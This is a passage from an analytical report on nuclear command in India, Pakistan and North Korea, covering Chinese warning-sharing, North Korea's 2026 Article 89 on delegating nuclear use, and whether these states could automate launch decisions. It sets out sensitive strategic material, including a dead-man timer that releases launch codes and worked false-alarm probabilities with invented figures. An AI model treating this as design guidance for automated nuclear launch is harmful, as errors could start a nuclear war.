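The strongest claim about May 2025 came from Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, who said on 4 July that China had given Pakistan "live inputs" during the fighting. As evidence, he said that when the two armies' heads of operations spoke, the Pakistani side knew an important Indian weapon was ready for action and asked India to pull it back.

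Ashok Kumar, who runs a research centre under India's defence ministry, had told Bloomberg in May that China helped Pakistan reorganise its radars and adjust satellite coverage of India before the fighting began. Neither man published supporting data.

On 7 July, Munir called suggestions of outside support "irresponsible and factually incorrect". China's foreign ministry described defence cooperation with Pakistan as normal and not aimed at any third country, which does not rule out sharing intelligence. Asif had said in June that it was normal for the two countries to share intelligence, including from satellites.

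India's generals have not agreed either. At the end of May, Chauhan said there was no sign of actual Chinese help during the conflict, and that Pakistan could have bought satellite images commercially, from China or elsewhere.

Some Chinese help with satellite images is plausible, and Asif's remark makes it more so. But Singh's example concerns a weapon that was ready to fire. Pakistan could have learned about it from a photograph, an intercepted message or a spy, and none of these would show that China could warn Pakistan of a missile launch within seconds.

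### Relying on another government's warning

Even if China did share launch warnings, Pakistan would have little time to act on them. An Indian ballistic missile on an ordinary path from Delhi would take about 495 seconds to reach Islamabad. If the Pentagon's figures held for this much shorter flight, a Chinese command centre would have the alert after 180 to 240 seconds. If passing it from a Chinese officer to a Pakistani one took another minute, Pakistan would have 195 to 255 seconds left. Under the earlier allowances, it would need 360 seconds to confirm the warning, reach the leader and send an order.

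The Chinese alert would be more useful as a check on Pakistan's own radar, if Pakistan had one that could track such missiles. If the radar produced a track at 110 seconds and officers spent three minutes confirming it, they would finish at 290 seconds. The Chinese alert would arrive at 240 to 300 seconds, about when they were deciding. Because infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

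China might also decide not to pass the warning on. Kidwai said in 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy" (reported by Kristensen and colleagues), so a Chinese alert could lead to a Pakistani nuclear launch. China would have reason to fear India's reaction and might want to hide how well its satellites work.

The possibility that China might withhold a warning makes the channel less useful even when it is working normally. In an example with invented figures, a Pakistani radar shows an incoming missile, and officers think there is an even chance that the track is false. Chinese satellites detect 90 per cent of real launches and never raise a false alarm. The table shows what the officers should conclude if Beijing sends no alert.

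| How often China would pass on a real warning | Chance that the missile is real if Beijing is silent |
|---|---|
| Always | 9% |
| Half the time | 35% |
| Never | 50% |

A partner's silence would be strong evidence of a false alarm if the partner always shared its warnings, but if it might withhold them, officers would still face a one-in-three chance that the missile was real and would remain under pressure to act.

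Pakistan would also have trouble checking Chinese alerts because it has no infrared satellites to measure the same launches itself. A processed report such as "two missiles, heading north-west" would leave out any doubts the Chinese analysts had. A software error or a hacker could produce a false report. China also has its own disputes with India and might present ambiguous evidence in whatever way suited it. Pakistan may act on such reports even when they make matters worse, as in Lisa Curtis's account of the 2019 crisis, in which Chinese information contributed to the escalation.

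A cautious Pakistani government could let a Chinese alert trigger only reversible steps, such as moving leaders to shelter and calling India on the hotline. If the alert could also trigger an automatic launch, or activate standing orders that let a commander fire, Pakistan's decision to use nuclear weapons would depend partly on a foreign government's satellites and staff.

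## 2026: the Iran war and North Korea's power to delegate nuclear use

On 23 March 2026, North Korea's parliament revised the constitution to let Kim Jong Un delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons. Twenty-three days earlier, the United States and Israel had begun a war in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The revised constitution does not require an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy assassinates Kim, although some news outlets connected the two events and reported that it did.

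### What Kim could learn from Iran

The defence analyst Bennett (2026) writes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. Both had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. They killed Khamenei and many other senior figures, but Iran's government survived and kept fighting. Responsible Statecraft's *Turns out having nukes provided the US very little leverage* adds that America's nuclear arsenal neither forced Iran to capitulate nor stopped it from retaliating.

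The Korea Economic Institute attributes Iran's resilience partly to its "mosaic defense", in which regional commanders take over decisions in wartime. Iran also had several centres of power, including the clergy, the regular armed forces and the Revolutionary Guard, which became dominant after Khamenei's death. In North Korea, the party and the army both answer to Kim. The institute doubts that his teenage daughter has the experience or the supporters to succeed him.

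Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call" for Pyongyang (The News International, *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed*, 2026). He thinks North Korea's leaders saw how quickly the attackers killed most of Iran's leadership and "must now be terrified".

Bennett argues instead that the US threat to end Kim's regime after a nuclear attack loses force if a campaign of that size could not bring down Iran's government. He also thinks intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good as it was on Iran's.

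Both can be right, because Lankov is concerned with the danger to Kim himself and Bennett with the danger to his regime. But Iran is an imperfect test of the American threat. The attackers in Iran used conventional weapons, while the threatened American response to a North Korean nuclear attack could involve nuclear weapons, which can kill a leader without landing as close to him. Iran's government also had institutions to fall back on that North Korea lacks.

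The earlier calculation of when Kim would fire first shows how these lessons could affect him. In it, s is his regime's chance of surviving if he waits and the allies attack, and f is its chance if he fires first. The figures are again invented.

| What Kim concludes from Iran | s | f | He fires if he thinks an attack is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5% | 20% | 84% |
| A surprise attack would kill most of the leadership at once | 1% | 20% | 81% |
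| Allied retaliation might not end the regime | 5% | 30% | 74% |
| The regime could outlast either kind of attack | 15% | 30% | 82% |

Fear alone changes little, because Kim already expected to lose if he waited. The lesson Bennett describes makes firing first more tempting, unless Kim also thinks his regime could survive a surprise attack. A workable plan for delegating nuclear authority might give him that confidence and make him more willing to wait.

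However, Kim could not safely copy Iran's wartime command for nuclear weapons. An Iranian commander who misjudges the situation may waste a conventional missile or hit the wrong target, but a North Korean commander who does so could start a nuclear war. If ten commanders each had a 1 per cent chance of firing wrongly during a week of fighting, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent. The new constitution gives the authority to a single body, which means fewer people could make that mistake.

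### Article 89

North Korea did not publish the revised text at first. South Korea's unification ministry released a copy on 5 May. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the North Korean web portal Naenara published the full text on 10 November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the constitution had been offline since March 2024, and cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the published text matches the version Seoul obtained.

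Under Article 89, Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, commands all the armed forces. The article separately gives the chairman command of the nuclear forces, and he "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*. The Institute for the Study of War compares this with the 2023 text, which had no separate rule for nuclear command.

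| | 2023 constitution | 2026 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands the armed forces | Kim (Article 103) | Kim (Article 89) |
| Who commands the nuclear forces | Not stated separately | Kim |
| Delegation of nuclear use | Not mentioned | Kim may delegate it to the nuclear command organisation |
| Can parliament recall Kim? | Yes | No |

Columbia Law School's *September 2023* describes a 2023 amendment to Article 58 of North Korea's constitution that committed the state to developing nuclear weapons to protect its existence and deter war. Article 56 now contains a similar commitment.

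The constitution allows Kim to delegate but does not require it, so he can legally keep all the authority himself. The Institute for the Study of War writes at one point that Kim "should" delegate, but its own translation of the article uses "may". Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), a report in Chinese on the text that Pyongyang published, also describes delegation as optional.

Article 89 also does not limit delegation to retaliation, so Kim could in principle authorise the organisation to use nuclear weapons first, under the broad conditions in the 2022 law. The articles on Kim's office do not name a successor or provide for his authority to pass to one if he dies.

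### The automatic strike that is not in the constitution

On 9 May, The News International said that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. Sinkewicz's Fox News article, *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (2026), repeated a similar story from The Telegraph. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* described Article 89's delegation clause correctly, but under a headline about automatic retaliation.

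No article of the 2026 constitution orders an automatic strike. The mistake is visible in The News International's own quotation, which attributes the sentence that a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, a separate document. Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen. The quoted sentence also dates from at least 2022, when the law was new and Davenport quoted the same words.

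The confusion may have begun with a closed briefing that South Korea's National Intelligence Service gave lawmakers on 7 May. The News International cites the briefing as its source for new retaliation procedures. Asia Business Daily's *NIS* and The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026) relay lawmakers' accounts of the briefing, but neither mentions an automatic strike. Asia Business Daily made a different error by reporting that the authority to use nuclear weapons had been "delegated to the Chairman", when the Chairman is the one who can delegate it.

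There is no public evidence that North Korea also amended its nuclear law. The News International called Article 3 of the law "revised", but its wording matches the 2022 text, and Bennett still attributed the clause to the 2022 law in September. A secret amendment is possible, since North Korea took more than seven months to publish its constitution.

The table shows how far the headlines were from both texts.

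| | Headlines in May 2026 | 2022 law | Article 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | An enemy kills Kim | An enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system | None stated |
| Result | The military must launch | An automatic strike under a plan decided in advance | The organisation can use nuclear weapons, if Kim has delegated that authority |
| Room for human judgment | None | Unclear | Yes |

The difference would matter if a missile killed Kim and the surviving members of the command organisation held his delegated authority. South Korean officials who believed the headlines would expect a nuclear launch whatever they did, and might bomb every launcher they could find. If they knew that the survivors could still choose, they could also try to contact the organisation and offer its members a reason not to fire.

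The 2022 law and the constitution may still be compatible. Kim could now let the organisation judge when the command system is in danger, a point the law leaves open. But the two texts could conflict if Kim had delegated the authority and an attack then killed him. The law would seem to require an immediate strike, while the constitution would have allowed him to leave the choice to the organisation. North Korea has not explained which text would prevail.

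### Old plans or new ones?

38 North's *Quick Take* says Article 89 very probably changes nothing in practice. In this view, North Korea has had plans for passing on nuclear authority for years and is using the article to tell audiences at home and abroad that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. It adds that the constitution probably combines revisions from several parliamentary sessions since 2021. If so, some of its wording may predate the Iran war, and the March session's timing, 23 days after the war began, is weak evidence of what caused the change.

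The main difficulty is 38 North's claim that the 2022 law already delegated this authority. In its own 2022 study, 38 North interpreted the law's automatic clause as a prepared order from Kim, not as delegation. North Korea may have had secret plans for delegation, but the 2022 law is weak evidence of them.

The Institute for the Study of War emphasises that North Korea had never before mentioned delegating nuclear command. It suggests that Kim wants to convince South Korea that killing him would not stop a nuclear response. It also connects the article to the spread of North Korea's nuclear weapons across more launchers and remote areas, where crews may lose contact with headquarters. This problem is likely to grow as the arsenal expands. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can produce enough material for another 7 to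 18 a year, which could add 35 to 90 in five years.

But Article 89 helps a remote missile crew less than this explanation implies, because the central organisation to which Kim can delegate also has to reach the crew. If bombs have cut every link to a mountain tunnel, the crew inside will hear from neither Kim nor the organisation. They could fire lawfully only if they already had an order or standing instructions, or if the organisation had passed its authority down before the links failed. Article 89 does not say whether the organisation may pass its authority down.

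In June, the Institute for the Study of War called the option to delegate "likely a necessary but insufficient step" and said it was unclear whether Kim was willing to use it. The institute's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) described North Korea as "adopting" a more delegated structure. That word is too strong for the public evidence, which shows a new legal option but no use of it.

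The rest of the constitution gives some reason to doubt that Kim wants to share power. It ends parliament's right to recall him and lets him veto laws and dismiss senior officials between sessions. South Korean intelligence told lawmakers that the changes had strengthened one-man rule, according to Asia Business Daily. An analyst quoted by DW said the constitution enshrined Kim's "exclusive right" to use nuclear weapons. Kim might feel secure enough to delegate in an emergency, since the organisation's members owe their posts to him, but he has also made it harder for anyone to act without his permission.

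Both views can be partly right, because a government can have a plan for years before admitting to it. Publishing the plan changed what North Korea tells its enemies, whether or not its officers had to learn anything new.

### What "may delegate" leaves open

Kim could, for example, delegate authority when American ships assembled off Korea and take it back when they left. The organisation could then launch without asking him during those few weeks. He could instead pre-delegate authority by signing an order in peacetime that took effect only after six hours without contact. Nobody else would have authority while he was in contact, but the order would take effect too late for a crew that would lose its missiles in the first hour.

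It is also unclear who would hold the authority. ConstitutionNet's *North Korea's amended constitution redefines borders and rejects reunification* summarises an early report that Kim could delegate to another "official", but the constitutional text names an organisation. Under the 2022 law, Kim appoints the organisation's members. 38 North calls it the Nuclear Forces Command and thinks it is subordinate to the State Affairs Commission. North Korea has not disclosed whether its commander could decide alone, whether the members would vote, or how many would have to survive for a decision to be valid.

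The organisation's location matters as much as its membership. If it shares Kim's bunker, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of destroying the bunker has the same chance of killing everyone with authority to launch. If it has its own, equally vulnerable bunker and the two attacks succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 36 per cent. A spy who knew both locations would remove much of the benefit.

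The table assumes that Kim has already delegated and that the organisation has any codes it needs.

| After an attack | What the organisation could do |
|---|---|
| Kim is dead, and it can reach the launchers | Order a launch, hold fire or negotiate |
| Kim is alive but out of contact | Order a launch that he might not want |
| Kim is dead, and it cannot reach the launchers | Nothing, unless the crews already have instructions |
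| Kim and the organisation's members are all dead | Nothing, so any response would depend on earlier orders |

Safeguards would matter most in the case described in the second row. Kim could require the organisation to wait, to confirm an attack from two independent sources, or to have several members enter separate codes. He could also limit its authority to retaliation or to certain missiles. The constitution contains none of these limits, and if they exist in secret orders, foreign governments can't take them into account.

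As in Pakistan, a legal power to delegate does not show that the leader has used it. Exercises could reveal more about North Korea's intentions than another legal text. If state media described a drill in which the organisation ordered a launch because it had lost contact with Kim, that would be the first public sign that North Korea was practising delegation.

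## Whether these states have the technology to automate nuclear command

Article 89 lets Kim Jong Un delegate nuclear authority to people, but he may not trust them, whereas a machine can't plot against him. India, Pakistan and North Korea could all build a device that releases a launch order when headquarters stops communicating, because it needs less computing power than a mobile phone has. Software that warns of an attack is harder to build because it depends on good sensors. A system that judges whether to retaliate is the hardest because nobody can test it properly.

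| | Fixed rule | Warning software | Judging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Release an order after a set time without contact | Combine sensor data into a warning | Decide whether to retaliate |
| Sensors | None, or a few that detect explosions | Radars, ideally with infrared satellites | The same, plus evidence of who attacked and whether the leader is alive |
| Communications | A regular signal from headquarters | Fast links from every sensor | Links that still work after an attack |
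| Data | None | Records of missiles, aircraft and false alarms | Attacks on a nuclear command system, of which there have been almost none |
| Testing | Unplug the link and see what happens | Missile tests and exercises | Mostly simulation |

### A timer and a radio link

Headquarters could send a coded signal every ten minutes to a box at each missile base, and each signal would reset a clock. If six hours passed without a signal, the box would release the unlocking codes to the crew. A chip costing a few dollars could do this.

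The difficult part is keeping the link working. If one link were down for 1 per cent of six-hour periods, the box would release the codes by mistake about 15 times a year. With two independent links, both would fail at once about every seven years, and with three, all would fail at once about every 685 years. But links are not independent in a war, because one air campaign can cut all of them. A government could leave the box switched off until a crisis, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter, but that is when the links are most likely to fail.

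An automated system that applied a fixed launch rule could not fire a mobile missile by itself, because a crew has to drive the launcher out of its tunnel, park it and raise the missile. For most of these arsenals, such a system would therefore amount to pre-delegation, with a machine triggering the officers' authority to launch.

All three states have the components to automate nuclear command. Pakistan announced an automated command network in 2012, and India's missile defence already links distant control centres. According to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026), North Korea reportedly used a "national integrated control system of strategic weapons" when its first destroyer fired six cruise missiles in March 2026. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Korean Peninsula Update* describes North Korea's nuclear trigger as built for "automated and prompt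 nuclear responses", but in the drills that state media reported, people gave and carried out the orders. North Korea's network itself may be the weak point. CSIS's *North Korea's Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities* finds that the country has rapidly developed its telecommunications and computing, but that remaining technical and operational limits may restrict what it can see in a war.

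### Who has the sensors for a warning

India is furthest ahead in warning software, because its missile defence computers already merge radar tracks and predict where a missile will land. Pakistan can watch for aircraft and cruise missiles but has no known ground radar for tracking ballistic missiles at long range.

North Korea has the least of the technology needed. Vann Van Diepen, a former US State Department official, notes in *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026) that the country had not tried to launch another reconnaissance satellite since a failure in May 2024. The party congress promised better satellites, but imaging satellites would not give warning of a missile launch. A Reuters report from March 2025, *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*, describes an early-warning radar aircraft, which is a more useful step.

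Russia could supply some of what North Korea lacks. South Korea's national security adviser said in November 2024 that Russia had supplied air defence equipment in return for North Korean troops. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* lists satellite components and AI among the technologies that Pyongyang is seeking. *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) reports a pact between the two countries' security services that covers Russia's highest level of secrecy. Such a pact would make it easier for Russia to share missile warnings, but it does not show which secrets the two countries have shared.

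### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose warning software decides once a day whether a nuclear attack is under way, detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand days without an attack. If a real attack comes once in 50 years, or about 18,250 days, the software will raise about 18 false alarms for each true one.

More generally, if p is the chance of an attack on a given day and f is the chance of a false alarm on a quiet day, the chance that an alarm is real is

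0.99p / (0.99p + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to some other cases. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 18,250 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Peacetime, with much better software | 1 in 18,250 | 1 in 100,000 | 84% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Severe crisis, with drones and conventional missiles in the air | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 17% |

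An alarm is far more likely to be correct in a severe crisis than in peacetime if the software's error rate stays the same. But the software would probably make more mistakes in a crisis. In May 2025, for example, Indian and Pakistani radars had to deal with hundreds of real, hostile objects that were not nuclear.

A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes. If a peacetime alarm required two independent detectors of the original quality to agree, 98 per cent of alarms would be real. An infrared satellite and a radar are close to independent, but the same flock of birds can cause false alarms in two radars. Even very good software for combining their data would not make the two radars independent.

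### North Korea's AI research and plans

In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North in January 2024, Hyuk Kim, a researcher at an American nonproliferation centre, used journals and state media to trace the country's AI work. The government founded an AI institute in 2013 and made it part of a new information ministry in 2021. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre in 2014 for work such as speech recognition and data analysis, and many universities have added AI programmes since 2018.

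A 2022 paper described a battle simulation that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. The program earned points for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. Hyuk Kim concluded that the simulation was meant to represent a small artillery battle. A program trained this way would learn how to fight but not whether to, because it earns no points for recognising that no attack has happened.

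In another paper, nuclear scientists used AI to arrange fuel in a power reactor so that no rod overheats. This civilian work has no bearing on launch decisions. Hyuk Kim found no foreign co-authors for these scientists. But someone with the same name as the battle paper's lead author had written with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020, one of whom was linked to a company under US financial restrictions.

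North Korea also acquires skills by deception. Its computer workers use false identities to get remote jobs, and some seek jobs at AI companies to learn or steal the technology, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026). About 20 companies with AI jobs contacted one worker in a single day. 38 North expects North Korea to experiment with "AI-based command structures for strategic forces", but this is a forecast, not a report of an existing system.

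North Korea's party congress of February 2026 made military AI official policy. The English summary in Pictorial Korea's *Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Special Issue* (2026) lists "various AI unmanned attack systems" among the new weapons. Yang writes in *Kim Jongun's South Korea-Targeted Strategic Weapons* that these include drones that recognise their targets from images. In the Pictorial Korea summary, Kim also said that improvements to the nuclear forces let North Korea carry out various plans in a crisis "according to our judgement and purpose", which suggests that people would choose among the plans.

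There is little other evidence of AI in North Korea's nuclear forces. That February, Kim said the nuclear-capable KN-25 "incorporates AI technology". According to 38 North, this could mean anything from aiming software to propaganda. Daily NK's *From drones to nukes, North Korea pushes AI military modernization plan* cites an anonymous military source who said that in August 2025 the General Staff ordered every service to plan AI-based combat systems. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reported that Kim was still mainly promoting drones in October 2026.

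### Chips, electricity and downloaded models

North Korea would struggle to train a leading AI model. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) cites a South Korean state think tank's finding that North Korea uses Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 chips and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 for AI. The Nvidia chips came out in 2016 and 2018, and the Snapdragon is an old phone processor. An anonymous source told Daily NK that powerful state agencies also order the newest chips through China, but did not say how many arrive. Electricity is also scarce. NK Insider's *2026* (2026) quotes a source who had heard of hospitals suspending operations because the supply was unstable.

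But North Korea could download a model instead of training one. A very large model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at half a byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. Thirty-two P100 chips, with 16 gigabytes each, could barely hold the model. They would run it slowly and draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles. A smaller model would fit on one chip. The security firm Genians found evidence that a North Korean hacking group, Kimsuky, had already set up tools for running AI models on its own machines, according to Deccan Chronicle's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026).

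Engineers can also retrain a downloaded model for a new task with far less data than its makers used. Hyuk Kim notes that the researcher who shares a name with the battle paper's author published work on this technique in 2023. Kim warns that sanctions do little to stop the spread of software because they mainly block physical goods.

A downloaded model can give North Korea or Pakistan some of the analytical ability of a much richer state. It could read radar logs, intercepted messages and foreign news, and suggest within seconds what they mean. But it would depend on whatever sensors and communication links survived an attack, and its users might not find flaws that its makers had left in it.

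### Khang Vu's argument

In *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), Khang Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, describes the case for automated retaliation but rejects it. The argument is that if North Korean weapons could choose targets and retaliate on their own after losing contact with the leadership, killing Kim would not protect his enemies. Faster launches would also give those enemies less time to destroy the missiles on the ground.

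His main objection is that the system could start a war by mistaking a temporary loss of communications for a decapitation strike, or a harmless object for a missile. North Korea's best source of battlefield data is probably Russia's war in Ukraine, a long land war across a large country. Seoul is only 50 km from the border, so a Korean war might look quite different. The nuclear forces would have to rely on simulations for training, and a system trained that way can fail when reality differs slightly from the simulations.

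Vu also expects enemies to attack the data centres that run the system. North Korea generated only 4.2 per cent as much electricity as South Korea in 2024, so it could not build many spare data centres. Kim might then interpret even a small attack on a power station as an attempt to disarm him.

The risk of mistakes is a stronger objection to automating nuclear command than the reliance on data centres. Training a large model takes a data centre, but the trained model could run on a rack of old chips in each bunker. The copies would be hard to destroy, but they would all make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be little evidence that they were right.

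Vu's scenario also needs less AI than he implies. A missile aimed at an airfield does not have to identify its target, because planners can enter the coordinates in peacetime. If loss of contact is the only trigger for launch, a timer is enough. AI would matter if the system had to work out why contact was lost, but that would require evidence that North Korea may not be able to collect.

Vu assumes that North Korea already pre-delegates launch authority to field commanders, but public evidence does not establish this. He also writes that the congress announced AI plans for every service, including the missile force. The published summary's list of new weapons mentions AI only for unmanned attack systems, though the order Daily NK reported would support his wider claim.

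### Too few examples to learn from

Software usually learns to recognise something from many labelled examples. Engineers can collect plenty for warning software, because states test missiles often. But no enemy has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state's command system with nuclear weapons, so software meant to judge whether such an attack has happened would have no real examples to learn from.

Engineers can simulate millions of attacks, but they have to decide what an attack looks like. They probably would not have included a missile taking off because a convoy crew left the missile's connectors plugged in, which India's air force says happened in 2022.

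A modern language model can handle unfamiliar cases better than older software could, because it was trained on accounts of wars, accidents and past false alarms and can apply them to a new case. It might have judged correctly that the missile India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 was not an attack. It is harder to show that the model would be right nearly every time.

If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, and p is its true chance of error in each, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below the value at which

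(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is about 3/n. The better detector in the earlier table has one false alarm in 100,000 quiet days. To confirm that rate, a tester would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years. Using old radar recordings could shorten the test, but they would contain few days from a severe crisis. If a judging system ran for ten years without wrongly ordering a launch, the tester could rule out only an annual risk above 26 per cent.

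No general has experience of nuclear war either, but an officer who doubts an order can telephone a colleague or stall. A machine could do this only if its designers had allowed for it.

### AI in India's and Pakistan's armed forces

India has the larger and older AI programme. In 1986, its defence research agency founded a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which also works on command networks. In 2019, the defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council under the minister and a Defence AI Project Agency to fund projects. It set aside 1 billion rupees a year for this work, then about $14 million, or roughly 0.03 per cent of India's average annual defence spending in the two decades after its 1998 nuclear tests. Total spending on military AI is higher, because other budgets pay for AI in radars and missiles.

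In July 2022, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, presented 75 military AI products for uses including surveillance, logistics and speech analysis. The Akashteer network, which the army used in May 2025, is stronger evidence of what India can do in combat than a list of products. Computing power is unlikely to hold India back. Its civilian AI programme, approved in March 2024, had a budget of about $1.25 billion, partly for shared chips.

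Pakistan set up a National Centre of Artificial Intelligence at a university in Islamabad in 2018, and its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. Pakistan publishes its defence budget under a few broad headings, so outsiders can't tell how much it spends on AI. In May 2025 its air force fought with aircraft, radars and missiles that shared data, and linking them takes much the same engineering as building warning software. None of this shows that Pakistan has put AI into nuclear launch decisions.

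### What each state could build

| | Fixed rule | Warning software | Judging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Within reach | Already part of its missile defence | Could build one, but not prove it reliable |
| Pakistan | Within reach | Within reach for aircraft and cruise missiles, but weak against ballistic missiles | The same |
| North Korea | Within reach | Could obtain the software, but has poor sensors | The same, with the least evidence to feed it |

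India could be the first of the three to have useful nuclear warning software, but its no-first-use policy gives it the least need to act on a warning. Pakistan is limited mainly by its sensors, so a Chinese radar would help it more than a better AI model.

North Korea has the strongest motive to automate retaliation but is the least able to tell whether an attack has happened. If Kim wanted such a system soon, he could be most confident that one based on a fixed rule would work as designed. However, that system would also be the least able to distinguish his death from a communications failure.

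## What the three governments and the region's experts say about AI in nuclear command

India has told the United Nations that people would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan wants a ban on military AI that works without human control. North Korea voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and is not known to have made any such promise. Outsiders cannot inspect the three command systems, so these positions are weak evidence of how the systems work, but they do show what each government is willing to promise.

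### The UN vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had introduced. In the resolution, member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. Mexico assured delegates that this one created no new mechanism (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

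The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists North Korea among the opponents, along with the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and three states without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and China abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

A government can intend to keep people in charge of launches and still object to a rule that covers the whole command system, or to a request that it publish its policy. The United States, France and Britain all opposed the resolution, although its text notes their statements in favour of human control. North Korea's vote against it is therefore weak evidence of whether Kim Jong Un would let a machine launch a missile. In December 2024, North Korea and Russia also cast the only two votes against a resolution on military AI in general.

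More governments backed a UN resolution on military AI in general than one on AI and nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in committee in 2025, the general resolution passed by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and the nuclear one by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

The resolution's request for published policies may not apply to India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves the term "nuclear-weapon state" for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and the resolution does not define it differently. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

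### India's promise

India (2025) explained its abstention after the committee vote. It accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". But it argued that governments do not yet agree on the basic concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the promise on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes the speech and suggests another reason for the abstention, India's fear that the resolution did not reflect the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. That is plausible, but India did not mention it when it explained its vote.

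India's promise is narrower than the resolution. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that leads to the decision or the equipment that carries it out. It also does not specify who would decide, so a decision by a general or a submarine captain would satisfy it as well as one by the prime minister. The table shows how both texts, read literally, apply to four possible arrangements.

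| Arrangement | India's promise | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI warns of an attack and the prime minister decides | Consistent | Consistent, if people oversee the AI |
| A general decides, using authority granted in advance | Consistent | Consistent |
| A timer releases the codes to a crew, who decide whether to fire | Consistent | Doubtful, because nobody oversees the release |
| A machine fires under a plan the leader approved earlier | Arguable, because a person decided in advance | Inconsistent, if the machine starts the launch |

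Neither text restricts delegation to people. A government could keep either promise and still let a brigade commander start a nuclear war.

Saalman reports that India also endorsed neither the 2023 Call to Action, which 58 states signed, nor the 2024 Blueprint for Action, which 63 states endorsed. Both came from the REAIM summits, a series of international conferences on responsible military AI. The 2024 text emphasises human control over the use of nuclear weapons. India has accepted that principle elsewhere, so its objection is probably to other parts of the text or to the forum.

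Saalman's February 2026 paper also describes a "concerted refusal" by Indian envoys to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. It bases this on interviews from 2018, and its section on India's position omits the country's November 2025 explanation of vote, so India has said slightly more than the paper suggests. India's 2022 catalogue of military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". The clearest official link between AI and nuclear weapons that Saalman found is a February 2025 statement by the director of a government missile laboratory, who said it was using AI to streamline production, including of the Agni missiles.

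India is more open about conventional weapons. It voted for the broader resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict (India, 2025). It also voted for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, while insisting that negotiations belong in the existing UN talks on conventional arms. In those talks, India said in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight were "essential". But it wanted any new rules to exempt weapons already in use under human supervision, an exemption that could cover much of its automated air defence.

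### Pakistan's call for a ban

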